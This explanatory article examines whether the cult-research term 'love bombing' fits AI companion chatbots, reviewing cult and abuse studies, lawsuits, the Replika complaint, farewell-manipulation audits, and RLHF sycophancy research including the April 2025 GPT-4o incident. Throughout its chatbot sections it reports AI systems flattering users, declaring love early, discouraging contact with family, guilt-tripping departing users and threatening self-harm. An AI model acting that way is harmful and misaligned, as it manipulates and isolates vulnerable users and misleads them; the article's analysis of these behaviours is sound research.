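# Love bombing and AI companion chatbots

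## What do researchers on cults and abuse mean by love bombing?

Love bombing means flooding a person with attention and affection, usually early on, to gain influence over them. The term comes from research on cults and abusive relationships. Since 2025, campaigners, journalists and a writer on cult language have applied it to chatbots, because some chatbots praise users lavishly, produce early declarations of love and respond to a goodbye with a plea to stay.

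A companion chatbot is one that a company sells, or that people use, as a friend or partner. General assistants such as ChatGPT count when users treat them this way. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts support. One source of it is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people or a scoring model rate more highly. "Love bombing" is an older term that people have used for at least two different things, so it needs to be defined before anyone can say whether it fits companion chatbots.

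### From a church to a couple

The expression dates from the 1970s and the Unification Church, a religious movement founded in Korea by Sun Myung Moon, whose members outsiders called Moonies. The magazine Kinfolk credits Moon with coining it. Other accounts credit the church's American members, and another movement of the time, the Children of God, also used the phrase. The Daily Omnivore's *Love Bombing* (2012) reproduces a translation of a 1978 speech in which Moon described members who smiled all the time, even at four in the morning, and suggested "love bomb" as a name for the effect. "Moonies have that kind of happy problem," he said. Moon used the term approvingly, to describe people who were full of love and showed it without deceit.

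Outsiders saw love bombing as a method. An article in The New York Review of Books followed a recruit called Chris, who became skilled at the technique, which the church taught. Chris also learned "heavenly deception", the doctrine that unredeemed people belong to Satan's world, so members need not be honest with them. Kinfolk reported that one former recruit went to a first meeting only because he thought the women inviting him were flirting.

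Critics' standard definition of love bombing comes from *Cults in Our Midst*, a mid-1990s book that the psychologist Margaret Singer wrote with Janja Lalich. Singer describes a coordinated effort, usually directed by leaders, in which long-term members all show a newcomer the same warmth. They feign friendship as "a deceptive ploy" to lure people in, using flattery, "verbal seduction", affectionate but usually nonsexual touching, and close attention to the newcomer's every remark. Since leaders usually, but not always, direct the effort, members can also love-bomb without orders, and the definition therefore depends on coordination and pretence.

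Even groups that former members regard as coercive do not always use love bombing. In 1997, former members of one small group described how it had courted promising newcomers with looks of approval and recognition, while deliberately acting indifferent about whether they joined, because obvious enticements would have revealed what it was doing. The former members doubted that anyone had planned this. They thought the leader and his helpers had mostly deceived themselves and often did not realise that control was the goal.

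Lalich later treated groups and couples together in *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups* (2025), which lists warning patterns that readers can compare with "a particular group or relationship". The patterns, taken from her book on recovering from cults and abusive relationships, include cutting ties with family and friends, giving inordinate amounts of time to the group and socialising only with other members. Love bombing is not on the list. Amanda Montell, a writer on cult language who has since applied the same vocabulary to ChatGPT, told the psychiatrist Howard Forman in Psychiatric Times' *Cultish* that "a toxic relationship is, in a lot of ways, a cult of 1", and she named love bombing among the techniques that cult leaders and abusive partners share.

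Love bombing in couples differs from love bombing in cults because there is no leadership coordinating a team of members. The focus is instead on what follows the initial affection. In *Psychology Today* in 2017, the psychiatrist Dale Archer described a sequence of idealisation, devaluation and discard, which may then start over. During idealisation, the abuser floods the partner with gifts, praise and promises. During devaluation, the abuser withdraws affection and criticises or punishes the partner instead, through shouting, silence or sometimes violence. This often starts when the partner shows some sign of caring about anything or anyone else. In the discard phase, the abuser ends the relationship.

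Archer also distinguished love bombing from ordinary infatuation by what happens once the two people are officially a couple. If the extravagant affection continues, the actions match the words and no devaluation follows, then "it's probably not love bombing". Archer added that so much attention might become annoying but is not unhealthy in itself. This test is sensible, but it only works in hindsight, so it can't help somebody three weeks into a whirlwind romance.

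English law comes at the matter from the other end, after the abuse has begun. Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 made controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or family member a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. Coercive control, the wider idea behind it, is a pattern of behaviour by which one person dominates another's daily life, with or without violence. A prosecutor has to prove four things:

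- the suspect repeatedly or continuously behaved in a controlling or coercive way;
- the two people were personally connected, as partners, former partners or relatives, for example;
- the behaviour had a serious effect, meaning either that the victim feared violence on at least two occasions or that serious alarm or distress substantially disrupted the victim's usual daily activities;
- the suspect knew, or ought to have known, that it would have such an effect.

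The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, lists love bombing among the tactics that suspects use. It uses the term for seemingly loving acts that a suspect performs intermittently during a course of abuse and then cites as proof that the abuse had stopped or did not count. Under the guidance, prosecutors should consider whether such acts form part of the offence.

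The charity Women's Aid welcomed the guidance, but the same statement described a different practice, a tactic of "the early stages of the relationship", when an abuser showers someone with gifts, compliments, texts, calls and promises "to set the scene for coercive control". Singer's recruits also receive intense attention at the start. The phrase therefore covers both early attention, which wins over a person who has no reason yet to stay, and occasional kindness during abuse, which works on a person who has good reason to leave and also makes the evidence of abuse less clear. The same abuser may well do both, but findings about one practice are not evidence about the other.

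### Five features

The five features below are drawn from the work of both cult researchers and people who work on abusive relationships, and no single author lists all five.

1. Affection out of proportion to acquaintance. Singer wrote of "instant companionship", and Women's Aid of attention that is excessive and inappropriate. The giver cannot yet know the person well enough to mean it.
2. Insincerity. For Singer the friendship is feigned. Archer asks whether actions match words, and the prosecutors' guidance refers only to what "appears to be" loving.
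3. Direction to someone's end. A church wants a recruit, or a partner wants control. Somebody other than the recipient stands to gain.
4. Separation from other people. Lalich's list has members cutting off family and friends, and the prosecutors' examples of controlling behaviour begin with isolating a person from both.
5. Later withdrawal or conditions. This is Archer's devaluation. The affection stops, or the recipient has to earn it by compliance.

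Of these features, separation and withdrawal belong mostly to the abuse that surrounds or follows love bombing, and an author can define love bombing without either. Disproportionate affection is the only feature a recipient can see immediately, and it proves little on its own. The British psychologist Oliver James, for example, recommended "love bombing" to parents of troubled children, meaning a period of one-to-one time in which the parent lavishes love on the child and, within reason, indulges every wish. His technique looks much the same, but it is meant to benefit the child.

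Leaders can also direct love bombing without the members who carry it out being insincere. A young church member who smiles at a stranger may mean it, even if the leaders who sent that member out are looking for recruits. Moon's description of happy members and Singer's description of a deceptive ploy could therefore both fit the same encounter.

### How well does it work?

Love bombing gave writers a way to explain how brainwashing could work without physical force. The theory of brainwashing came from studies of people whom Communist captors had held by force in China and during the Korean War, but visitors to a Unification Church weekend were free to leave. Writers who wanted to apply the theory to these visitors therefore argued that affection, guilt and other psychological pressures could have the same effect as force. If they were right, the weekends should have produced many converts.

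Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied the Unification Church after it approached her, hoping for a fairer account than its critics gave. She spent about two years negotiating terms, which included independent funding and a complete list of the British members. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalled that she interviewed a random sample of members, usually for eight hours or more each, gave questionnaires to members and control groups, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. Her book *The Making of a Moonie*, first published in 1984, has a chapter on control of the environment, deception and "love-bombing". She received some of this treatment herself. Someone in Liverpool told her that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she was given a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend", according to a *Spectator*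 review of the book, *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984).

Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. Ninety per cent did not become members, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Sexton's review puts full-time membership after two years at 4%, and a later summary by cult critics puts it at just under 4%. The two differ on how many joined for longer than a week (10% in the review, 8% in the summary), but their two-year figures are consistent with Barker's own account, in which about a tenth joined and more than half of those left, leaving fewer than 5%. Barker noted that an American study of 104 potential converts had similar results. In 2006, the economist Laurence Iannaccone used her counts to calculate that fewer than one in 200 of everyone who visited a centre even once were still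 members two years later.

From this Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". In *Religious Movements*, Barker (1986) argued that mind control could hardly be an adequate explanation for membership. She accepted that converts were influenced, but on a scale from rational choice to irresistible brainwashing, she placed the answer much closer to rational choice. Sexton summarized the methods as ones that "work a bit, but not very well".

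In a 1998 reply, a group of cult researchers drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They argued that it was remarkable for a short workshop to turn almost 4% of the people who attended into full-time missionaries for the Unification Church. By comparison, only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's evangelical rallies answered the call to come forward, and they went home afterwards to their jobs and families. The researchers compared mind control to a fishing net, which is still a net even though most fish swim through the holes.

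The point about yield has some merit. A method that fails nineteen times in twenty can still gain members if recruiters meet enough people, and the change is enormous for the few who stay. But the comparison with Graham is loose, since a stadium crowd is not much like people who have already agreed to spend a weekend with a strange church. The comparison with a net is weaker still, because if mind control is defined by its conditions and never by its results, as these writers proposed, no recruitment figure could be evidence against it.

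Neither side's number isolates the effect of love bombing, because the workshop combined flattery with constant company, lectures, little time to think and, by Sexton's account, silence about important facts. Of the American members, 18% said they had not realised until after joining that the church was Moon's. Nobody ran a workshop without the affection for comparison. The nearest thing to a close study is *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (Galanti, 1984), an anthropologist's report on a three-day workshop at a church camp in northern California, which she attended under an assumed identity. She had expected brainwashing and did not find it, but was struck by how much subtle, friendly socialisation had influenced her. The report describes only one person's experience, though she was influenced despite having come forewarned.

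The disagreement is partly between two disciplines. Those who saw converts as victims tended to be psychologists and psychiatrists, including Singer. Barker complained that they relied on former members, particularly those whom "deprogrammers" had seized and held until they renounced the faith. People who left by themselves gave much milder accounts. The sociologists were also biased. Barker told colleagues in 1995 that some of them had withheld damaging facts about the movements for fear that opponents would use them to justify kidnappings. In *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, Kent and Lindquist (2020) blame sociology's lack of an agreed theory, which lets political and ideological values determine what sociologists study and whom they believe.

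Some researchers who defend the idea of brainwashing have since argued that it keeps members rather than recruits them. Langone (2002), in *Cults, Conversion, Science, & Harm*, attributed this view to two sociologists, Benjamin Zablocki and Stephen Kent. Zablocki (2005), in *Methodological Fallacies in Anthony's Critique of Exit Cost Analysis*, wrote that charismatic appeal brings people into cults and that brainwashing, in some instances, holds them there. This view is consistent with Barker's 90%, who never joined and so would not have been exposed to brainwashing. It is harder to reconcile with the joiners who left within two years. It also limits the initial flood of affection to introducing people to the group. If affection helps to keep members, it is more likely to be the intermittent kind that the prosecutors describe. The former members who wrote in 1997 reported that their leader's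 adulation came and went after a person had committed, and that it went to those who were useful to him.

There is far less research on love bombing in couples. Strutzenberg, Wiersma-Mosley and colleagues (2017), in *Love-bombing*, described their survey as the first empirical study of the behaviour. It appeared in a student journal of the University of Arkansas's agriculture college. They defined love bombing as excessive communication at the start of a romance "in order to obtain power and control" over the other person's life, as a way of feeding the bomber's narcissism. They surveyed 484 students aged 18 to 30 at one large southern university. Love-bombing behaviour was associated with more narcissistic tendencies, lower self-esteem and insecure attachment, both anxious and avoidant.

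Those correlations come from one student population and concern the people who love bomb. The survey does not show how love bombing affects recipients, a question Strutzenberg and colleagues left to future research. Their definition also includes a motive, which is hard to measure with a questionnaire.

Little research has followed this study. The relationship podcast Multiamory's *Love Bombing* looked for research on the subject and found only this one study, which many popular articles cite. Newer work measures related behaviour. *Psychological Violence and Attitudes Towards Love in Intimate Partner Relationships* (2026) used a 46-item questionnaire with university students. Ten items cover devaluation, such as a partner who rejects displays of affection. Only two cover "apparent kindness", and the sample item describes a partner who dislikes the other going out alone and calls it protection,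 which is closer to isolation than to a flood of compliments.

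## Which chatbot behaviour has been called love bombing?

In 2025 two people applied the term to different chatbot behaviours. In January Sam Hiner, who directs a campaign group called the Young People's Alliance, used it for Replika, an app that offers AI friends, girlfriends and boyfriends. He objected to intimate messages that arrive too soon, which is the first of the five features. In November Amanda Montell used it for ChatGPT. She had in mind a chatbot that presents itself as the only source of help, which is closer to separating the user from other people.

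### The complaint against Replika

Hiner's group and two others, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. "They're love-bombing users," Hiner told TIME, "sending these very emotionally intimate messages early on" to get them hooked. *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing* (Chow, 2025) reports the remark and the main points of the complaint.

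Much of the complaint concerns advertising. The groups accuse Luka of misrepresenting research, making health claims without evidence and running testimonials from people who do not exist. The part about design is closer to Hiner's remark. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* argues that Luka makes its bots seem as human as possible and so leads users into unhealthy attachments. The groups also say that a bot sends a blurred "romantic" image, and that a user who taps on it gets an offer to buy the premium version. They say other prompts to upgrade arrive during emotionally or sexually charged moments in the conversation.

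The best support for Hiner's wording is a 2023 study that TIME cited. The study found that Replika bots tried to speed up relationships, for example by "giving presents" and starting conversations about confessing love, and that users became attached in as little as two weeks. The presents and confessions are a fair match for early, disproportionate affection. The speed of attachment is weaker evidence, because people who download an app for company may become attached quickly whatever it sends them.

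Replika did not answer TIME's requests for comment. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had replied to earlier criticism in the Washington Post in 2024, arguing that nobody can "account for every single possible thing that people say in chat" and that the technology had improved a lot. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about stray replies, but it doesn't address a recurring pattern of presents and early confessions, and especially not a sales prompt, which somebody has to design.

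The FTC does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. It has opened a wider inquiry into AI companions, under a resolution that lets its staff compel companies to explain how they develop characters and how they test for harm before and after release.

### ChatGPT and the Shamblin lawsuit

Montell told TechCrunch that there was "definitely some love-bombing going on" with ChatGPT, and compared it to cult leaders who present themselves as "the one and only answer" to a follower's problems. Landymore relayed her comments in *ChatGPT Encouraged a Suicidal Man to Isolate From Friends and Family*, an article about a lawsuit that Zane Shamblin's family brought against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Shamblin, a 23-year-old student from Texas, died by suicide in July 2025.

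Shamblin's family alleges the following. He first used ChatGPT for coursework and recipes. The conversations became intensely emotional after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model, and eventually he and the chatbot were telling each other "I love you", as Tuquero (2025) recounts from court documents. When he stopped answering his parents' calls, ChatGPT endorsed the decision. When he felt guilty about ignoring his mother's birthday, it replied that "you don't owe anyone your presence" just because of a date. His worried parents asked for a welfare check. ChatGPT called the check "violating", encouraged him not to answer their messages and added, "whatever you need today, i got you".

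In a statement to PCMag, OpenAI called the case and six others filed with it "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". It said it was reviewing the filings and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support. In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits over ChatGPT, including the Shamblin family's (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The proceeding was still open in October, when the campaigners behind four new suits expected them to be added to it (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in the same week, citing the sycophancy of some of its models and their imitation of human emotion. No court appears to have ruled on the Shamblin family's allegations.

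Montell has not studied recruits as Singer and Barker did. No academic specialist in cults or domestic abuse seems to have applied the term "love bombing" to chatbots in print, or argued against doing so. The researchers who have measured the behaviour come from marketing and computing, and they use other terms, such as "emotional manipulation". Deciding whether their findings amount to love bombing therefore requires comparing them with each of its features.

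### Affection that comes early

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Escalation was one of the main themes. A woman who used Character.AI, an app where people talk to characters that other users have written, recalled a character telling her "You're the most important person in my life" in what amounted to a marriage proposal. Another participant complained that her companion made every topic sexual and continued after she objected.

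It is harder to establish who started the romance than these stories suggest. One man said ChatGPT became flirtatious unprompted, before they had any romance. His example comes from a role-play he had set up, in which the two slept in separate rooms, and the chatbot then wrote its character into his bed. The clearest unprompted case involved a woman who used Claude and Gemini, two general assistants. At the end of an essay on a topic they had been discussing, the chatbot added thanks to "my human partner". She asked what it meant, the chatbot asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. Even in this case, the chatbot had used only one ambiguous word before she pursued it.

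The study does not report how many participants encountered each behaviour, and a sample of 16 would be too small to show how common each one is. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, and all of them chose which excerpts to share.

A much larger collection of conversations is evidence against the idea that chatbots flood users with affection. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots that users of companion apps had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They used a program to score each turn for eight emotions, then compared the users' scores with the chatbots'. When a user's message scored high on joy, love or sadness, the reply tended to score higher on the same emotion, and the link was strongest for joy and love. Overall, the chatbots' messages scored higher than the users' on joy and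 optimism and lower on anger and disgust, with no significant difference on love.

Chu and colleagues also looked at which side first expressed an emotion strongly. Users led for seven of the eight emotions. That looks more like mirroring than love bombing, since a recruiter who only returned newcomers' warmth would not recruit many of them. But the screenshots may not be typical, because people post the exchanges they find funny or shocking, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge. The median screenshot also contains only five turns, so it may well start partway through a conversation in which somebody had already brought up love. The data are also old for this field, ending several months before the release of GPT-4o.

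### Saying goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps reply when a user tries to leave. In each conversation, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the authors judged whether each was manipulative.

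The rates were 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. On Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, the rate was zero. The paper's figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Its abstract applies that figure to all 1,200 farewells, but the average would be 31% with Flourish included. The abstract also describes the farewells as "real", although a program wrote the user's side of the conversation. Real people often leave without saying goodbye. In three other sets of conversations that De Freitas and colleagues checked, between 12% and 23% contained a goodbye, although more than half of the longest ones did.

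Not all of these replies are affectionate. De Freitas and colleagues sorted them into six tactics. The closest to love bombing is what they call emotional neglect, in which the chatbot implies that the user's departure will hurt it, as in "I exist solely for you, remember?" This tactic made up 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps. The other tactics ranged from protesting that the user was leaving too soon to refusing to let the user go. In the smallest group, 3% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

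In a follow-up experiment, the researchers tested whether these tactics worked. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the study and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average time stayed afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
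|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint of something still to tell | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protest at leaving so soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five farewell tactics kept people longer than the ordinary farewell. De Freitas and colleagues put the largest effect at up to 14 times, and it came from a line that expressed no affection: "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The plea of need had the smallest effect. Curiosity explained why people stayed for the unfinished remark, and anger explained some of the extra messages after other farewells. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effect. Among 250 people who wrote back, three quarters repeated that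 they were leaving, and many did so politely. One participant told the pleading chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". In a final experiment, needy and coercive farewells drew the most negative reactions, including a stronger wish to quit the app.

Telling users that the chatbot needs them is therefore a fairly poor way to keep them from leaving when they have known it for only 15 minutes, though it may work better later. De Freitas and colleagues expected little guilt after one short conversation, because guilt usually depends on closeness. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had used Replika for up to three months when she decided to delete it, and she said its farewell "made me second-guess everything".

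Role-play also makes these figures harder to interpret. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of those may be clingy or menacing because their creators wanted drama. A reply in which a character grabs the user's arm reads like that kind of fiction. Such characters can't be the whole explanation, since Replika produced manipulative replies 31% of the time with a new profile for every conversation. But the audit does not distinguish a character's behaviour from the app's.

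The present evidence suggests that early and excessive affection is common on companion apps, though much of what keeps users talking there is something else. De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left out general assistants like ChatGPT, and Chu and colleagues collected their screenshots from forums about companion apps, so neither study shows how common the behaviour is among general assistants. Still, six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had their relationships with general assistants. An audit of 59 language models by Martin Hilbert and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, found that expressions of intimacy towards users rose rapidly in mid-2024, Tuquero reports. But a rise in intimate language is not the same as an unprompted declaration of love, and nobody seems to have measured how often general assistants make one.

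### Other people

Evidence that chatbots separate users from other people consists of a few cases, some of them serious. The most serious involve ChatGPT and include lawsuits by the Shamblin family and by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025. Raine had written that ChatGPT was his only friend, apart perhaps from his brother. According to court records, ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything and was "still your friend". Taken at face value, this reply is closer to a cult recruiter's technique than anything in the farewell study, because it sets the chatbot's understanding of Raine against his brother's.

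OpenAI disputes this account, arguing in the Raine case that the suit used selective portions of the chats, which "require more context", and that ChatGPT had directed the boy to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend family and helplines and still sometimes describe itself as the one who really understands. Judging how the two balanced out over months would require the full transcripts, which OpenAI gave to the court under seal.

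The interviews contain milder examples. When one participant's parents disapproved of her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her and promised to stay by her side. Many human friends would have said the same. More unusually, a Character.AI user's chatbot responded with jealousy when she told it about her real boyfriend, so she began calling him her "boy best friend" to avoid conflict. When she travelled to see him, the chatbot sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with a person "and not me right now?" She disliked this but went on the trip anyway.

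Replika has also encouraged human contact rather than isolation. It told a user who planned to go out and meet people, "You should talk to people. But until then, you always have me." The second sentence may work to keep the user attached. Chen and Hiniker say only that chatbots placed themselves above friends and family "in some cases", and no study has compared how often chatbots discourage human contact with how often they encourage it.

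### Withdrawal and conditions

Devaluation, the punishing phase in Archer's account of abusive couples, hardly appears in the chatbot evidence, but Chen and Hiniker report that companions made their love conditional on what the user put into the relationship. Their most concrete example is a woman whose AI boyfriend angrily blocked her during arguments, so she had to win him back. The app allowed a limited number of free messages a day, and she said she used them up quickly during these fights and "then you have to pay for more."

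Another participant's experience looks much like the full cycle. Her Character.AI companion seemed a gentleman at first, but later it told her she looked like an idiot and objected to the dress she wanted to wear to a party. When she tried to end things, it threatened suicide, which scared her enough to put her off AI relationships. The character came from a novel she had not read, in which he has a mental illness, and another user had written him that way. Her distress was real and she had not knowingly chosen the role, but the cruelty probably came from the character rather than from how the app generally behaves.

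More often, the companions in these interviews were clingy. One repeatedly asked its user every morning whether she really loved him. Another, ChatGPT in an established relationship, responded to a complaint about being tired of studying by asking whether the user would stop talking to it once life improved. Demands for reassurance burden the user, and Chen and Hiniker's participants felt obliged to meet them, but they differ from withdrawing affection. Chu and colleagues' scores fit this pattern, since the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than the people they were talking to, and expressed more anger mainly after the user did.

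*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), a taxonomy of harmful behaviour by Replika, includes a category for chatbots that coerce or control the user or assert dominance over them. It lists manipulation separately, at 3.5%, with mostly commercial examples, such as pressing users to buy virtual outfits or to upgrade to a more advanced type of relationship. The paid upgrade makes greater intimacy conditional in a sense, although the user can see the price beforehand.

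## Why do chatbots behave this way, and does anyone intend it?

Chat transcripts can't show whether a chatbot's affection is insincere or serves someone's purpose, because both depend on how the company built the chatbot and what the company wanted. The answer also differs between products, since some affectionate behaviour results from training in which nobody asked for affection, and some from written instructions to act like a person in love.

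### Preference training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then usually train it on examples of good answers. Preference training comes next. Its technical name is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A scoring model learns from these choices to give every answer a number. The gap between two numbers predicts how often people would prefer one answer to the other.
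3. The chatbot writes answers, the scoring model rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty holds the chatbot near its starting behaviour, so that it doesn't chase the score into nonsense.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this training affects a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In the idealised case they analyse, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score / penalty weight), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

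Suppose a user shares a poem, the model can give either a flattering answer or an honest one, and raters prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time. The score gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the penalty weight is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e to the power 4.05, or about 58. A model that flattered half the time before training would then do so about 98% of the time.

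| Flattering answers before training | After training, penalty weight 1 | After training, penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |

With the weaker penalty, the model almost always gives the kind of answer that a slight majority of raters prefer. If 60% of raters instead preferred the honest answer, flattery would fall from half of all answers to under 2%. The outcome therefore depends on which kind of answer real raters prefer, and by how much.

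Shapira and colleagues tested this on publicly available scoring models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and compared the average scores. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the top-scoring reply from a larger pool made sycophancy more common, while on the rest it made sycophancy rarer. The mathematics would apply equally to endearments or declarations of love if raters like them, but the study tested only agreement about facts.

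They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because someone with a misconception tends to like an answer that confirms it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, each of which had looked good on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought the ratings had probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

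Before launch, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The company went with the users' judgment and released it. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

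In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Although "disingenuous" comes close to "insincere", by OpenAI's own account, the only one available, staff misread their measurements and nobody set out to fake affection.

The April version lasted a few days, but many people were fond of GPT-4o in its other versions. TechRadar reported a swift backlash when OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, and the company brought it back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users preferred its "conversational style and warmth". Their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the company gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. The removal caused fresh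 anger, and some users began building their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

These protests complicate the comparison with a recruiter, because users were asking for the warmth and the company was taking it away. But attention can still be called love bombing when people enjoy it, as some of the Unification Church's recruits did.

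### Warmth without raters

Sycophancy can also increase when no rater has rewarded it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, telling it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, then asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

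The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets, by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. When the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. This is a problem for companion chatbots, whose users are likely to include sad people with mistaken beliefs about themselves.

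Ibrahim and colleagues checked other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone did not explain the warm models' worse performance. The warm models also kept their mathematical ability and general knowledge, though the smallest lost some of that knowledge. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

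One possible explanation is that warmth and honesty often conflict in human writing, so a model that learns to be warm also learns to avoid contradicting people. A company that trains a model only to be friendly could therefore make it flattering as well. The five models tested all date from 2024, and commercial developers use more elaborate training, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain.

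### Characters written to be in love

Companion apps often shape a chatbot's behavior more deliberately, through persona instructions. A company or a user writes these to define a character, and the model receives them before the conversation starts. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Ani, an animated girlfriend in its Grok app. Instructions that users extracted and published soon afterwards described the character as the user's girlfriend, madly in love, extremely jealous and in a codependent relationship. The app also kept a relationship score that rose as the user chatted, and higher scores unlocked more revealing outfits.

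Someone wrote early, disproportionate affection into Ani's specification, along with jealousy, so no theory of training is needed to explain the affection.

A company also has to decide to let its chatbot send unprompted messages. One Character.AI user who was travelling received a notification asking why she was with somebody else. A language model produces text only when software runs it, so that message depended on a feature for contacting absent users. The model could have produced the jealous wording from the character's description and the earlier chat, without an employee writing it.

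The commercial motive is fairly plain. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that firms profit from keeping users engaged and therefore have a strong incentive to build chatbots that create rapport through emotional language. This incentive is strongest for apps that sell advertising or charge by the message. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from longer conversations and pays more for computing. But it needs subscribers not to cancel, so it has a reason to encourage attachment even if it would prefer shorter conversations. Flourish, an app run by a public benefit corporation, showed no manipulative farewells, which is consistent with the idea that incentives matter, but it is a single app.

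### Does this count as intent?

In Singer's definition, leaders usually direct the affection and members deliver it. On one view of chatbots, the company takes the leaders' place and the model takes the members'. Krook's account of manipulation fits this view. It requires an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to do so and some deniability, but the incentive may come from a different person or system than the one doing the manipulating. The incentive could therefore be the company's even though the chatbot writes the messages.

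This description fits Ani well but GPT-4o poorly. OpenAI had a commercial incentive to please users, but its published rules already discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew the April update within days of releasing it. An incentive can shape a product without anyone planning it, if the company keeps whichever version users rate more highly. That process involves some direction, but much less than when a church leader sends members out to smile at strangers.

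The opposing view is that the affection is a by-product and nobody feigns it. To feign friendship, a person has to know that the friendship isn't there. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that even experts describe AI systems in the language of intention, which assumes the understanding or agency that is in dispute. If a model has no feelings and no awareness that it lacks them, its declaration of love is false, but the model isn't pretending. The warmth experiments lend this view some support, because they produced sycophancy that wasn't part of the training instructions.

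Freire and colleagues distinguish between users who attribute a mind to a machine and designers who deliberately encourage this by adding names, voices and emotional language. A company that designs a chatbot's persona this way can hardly call the resulting affection an accident.

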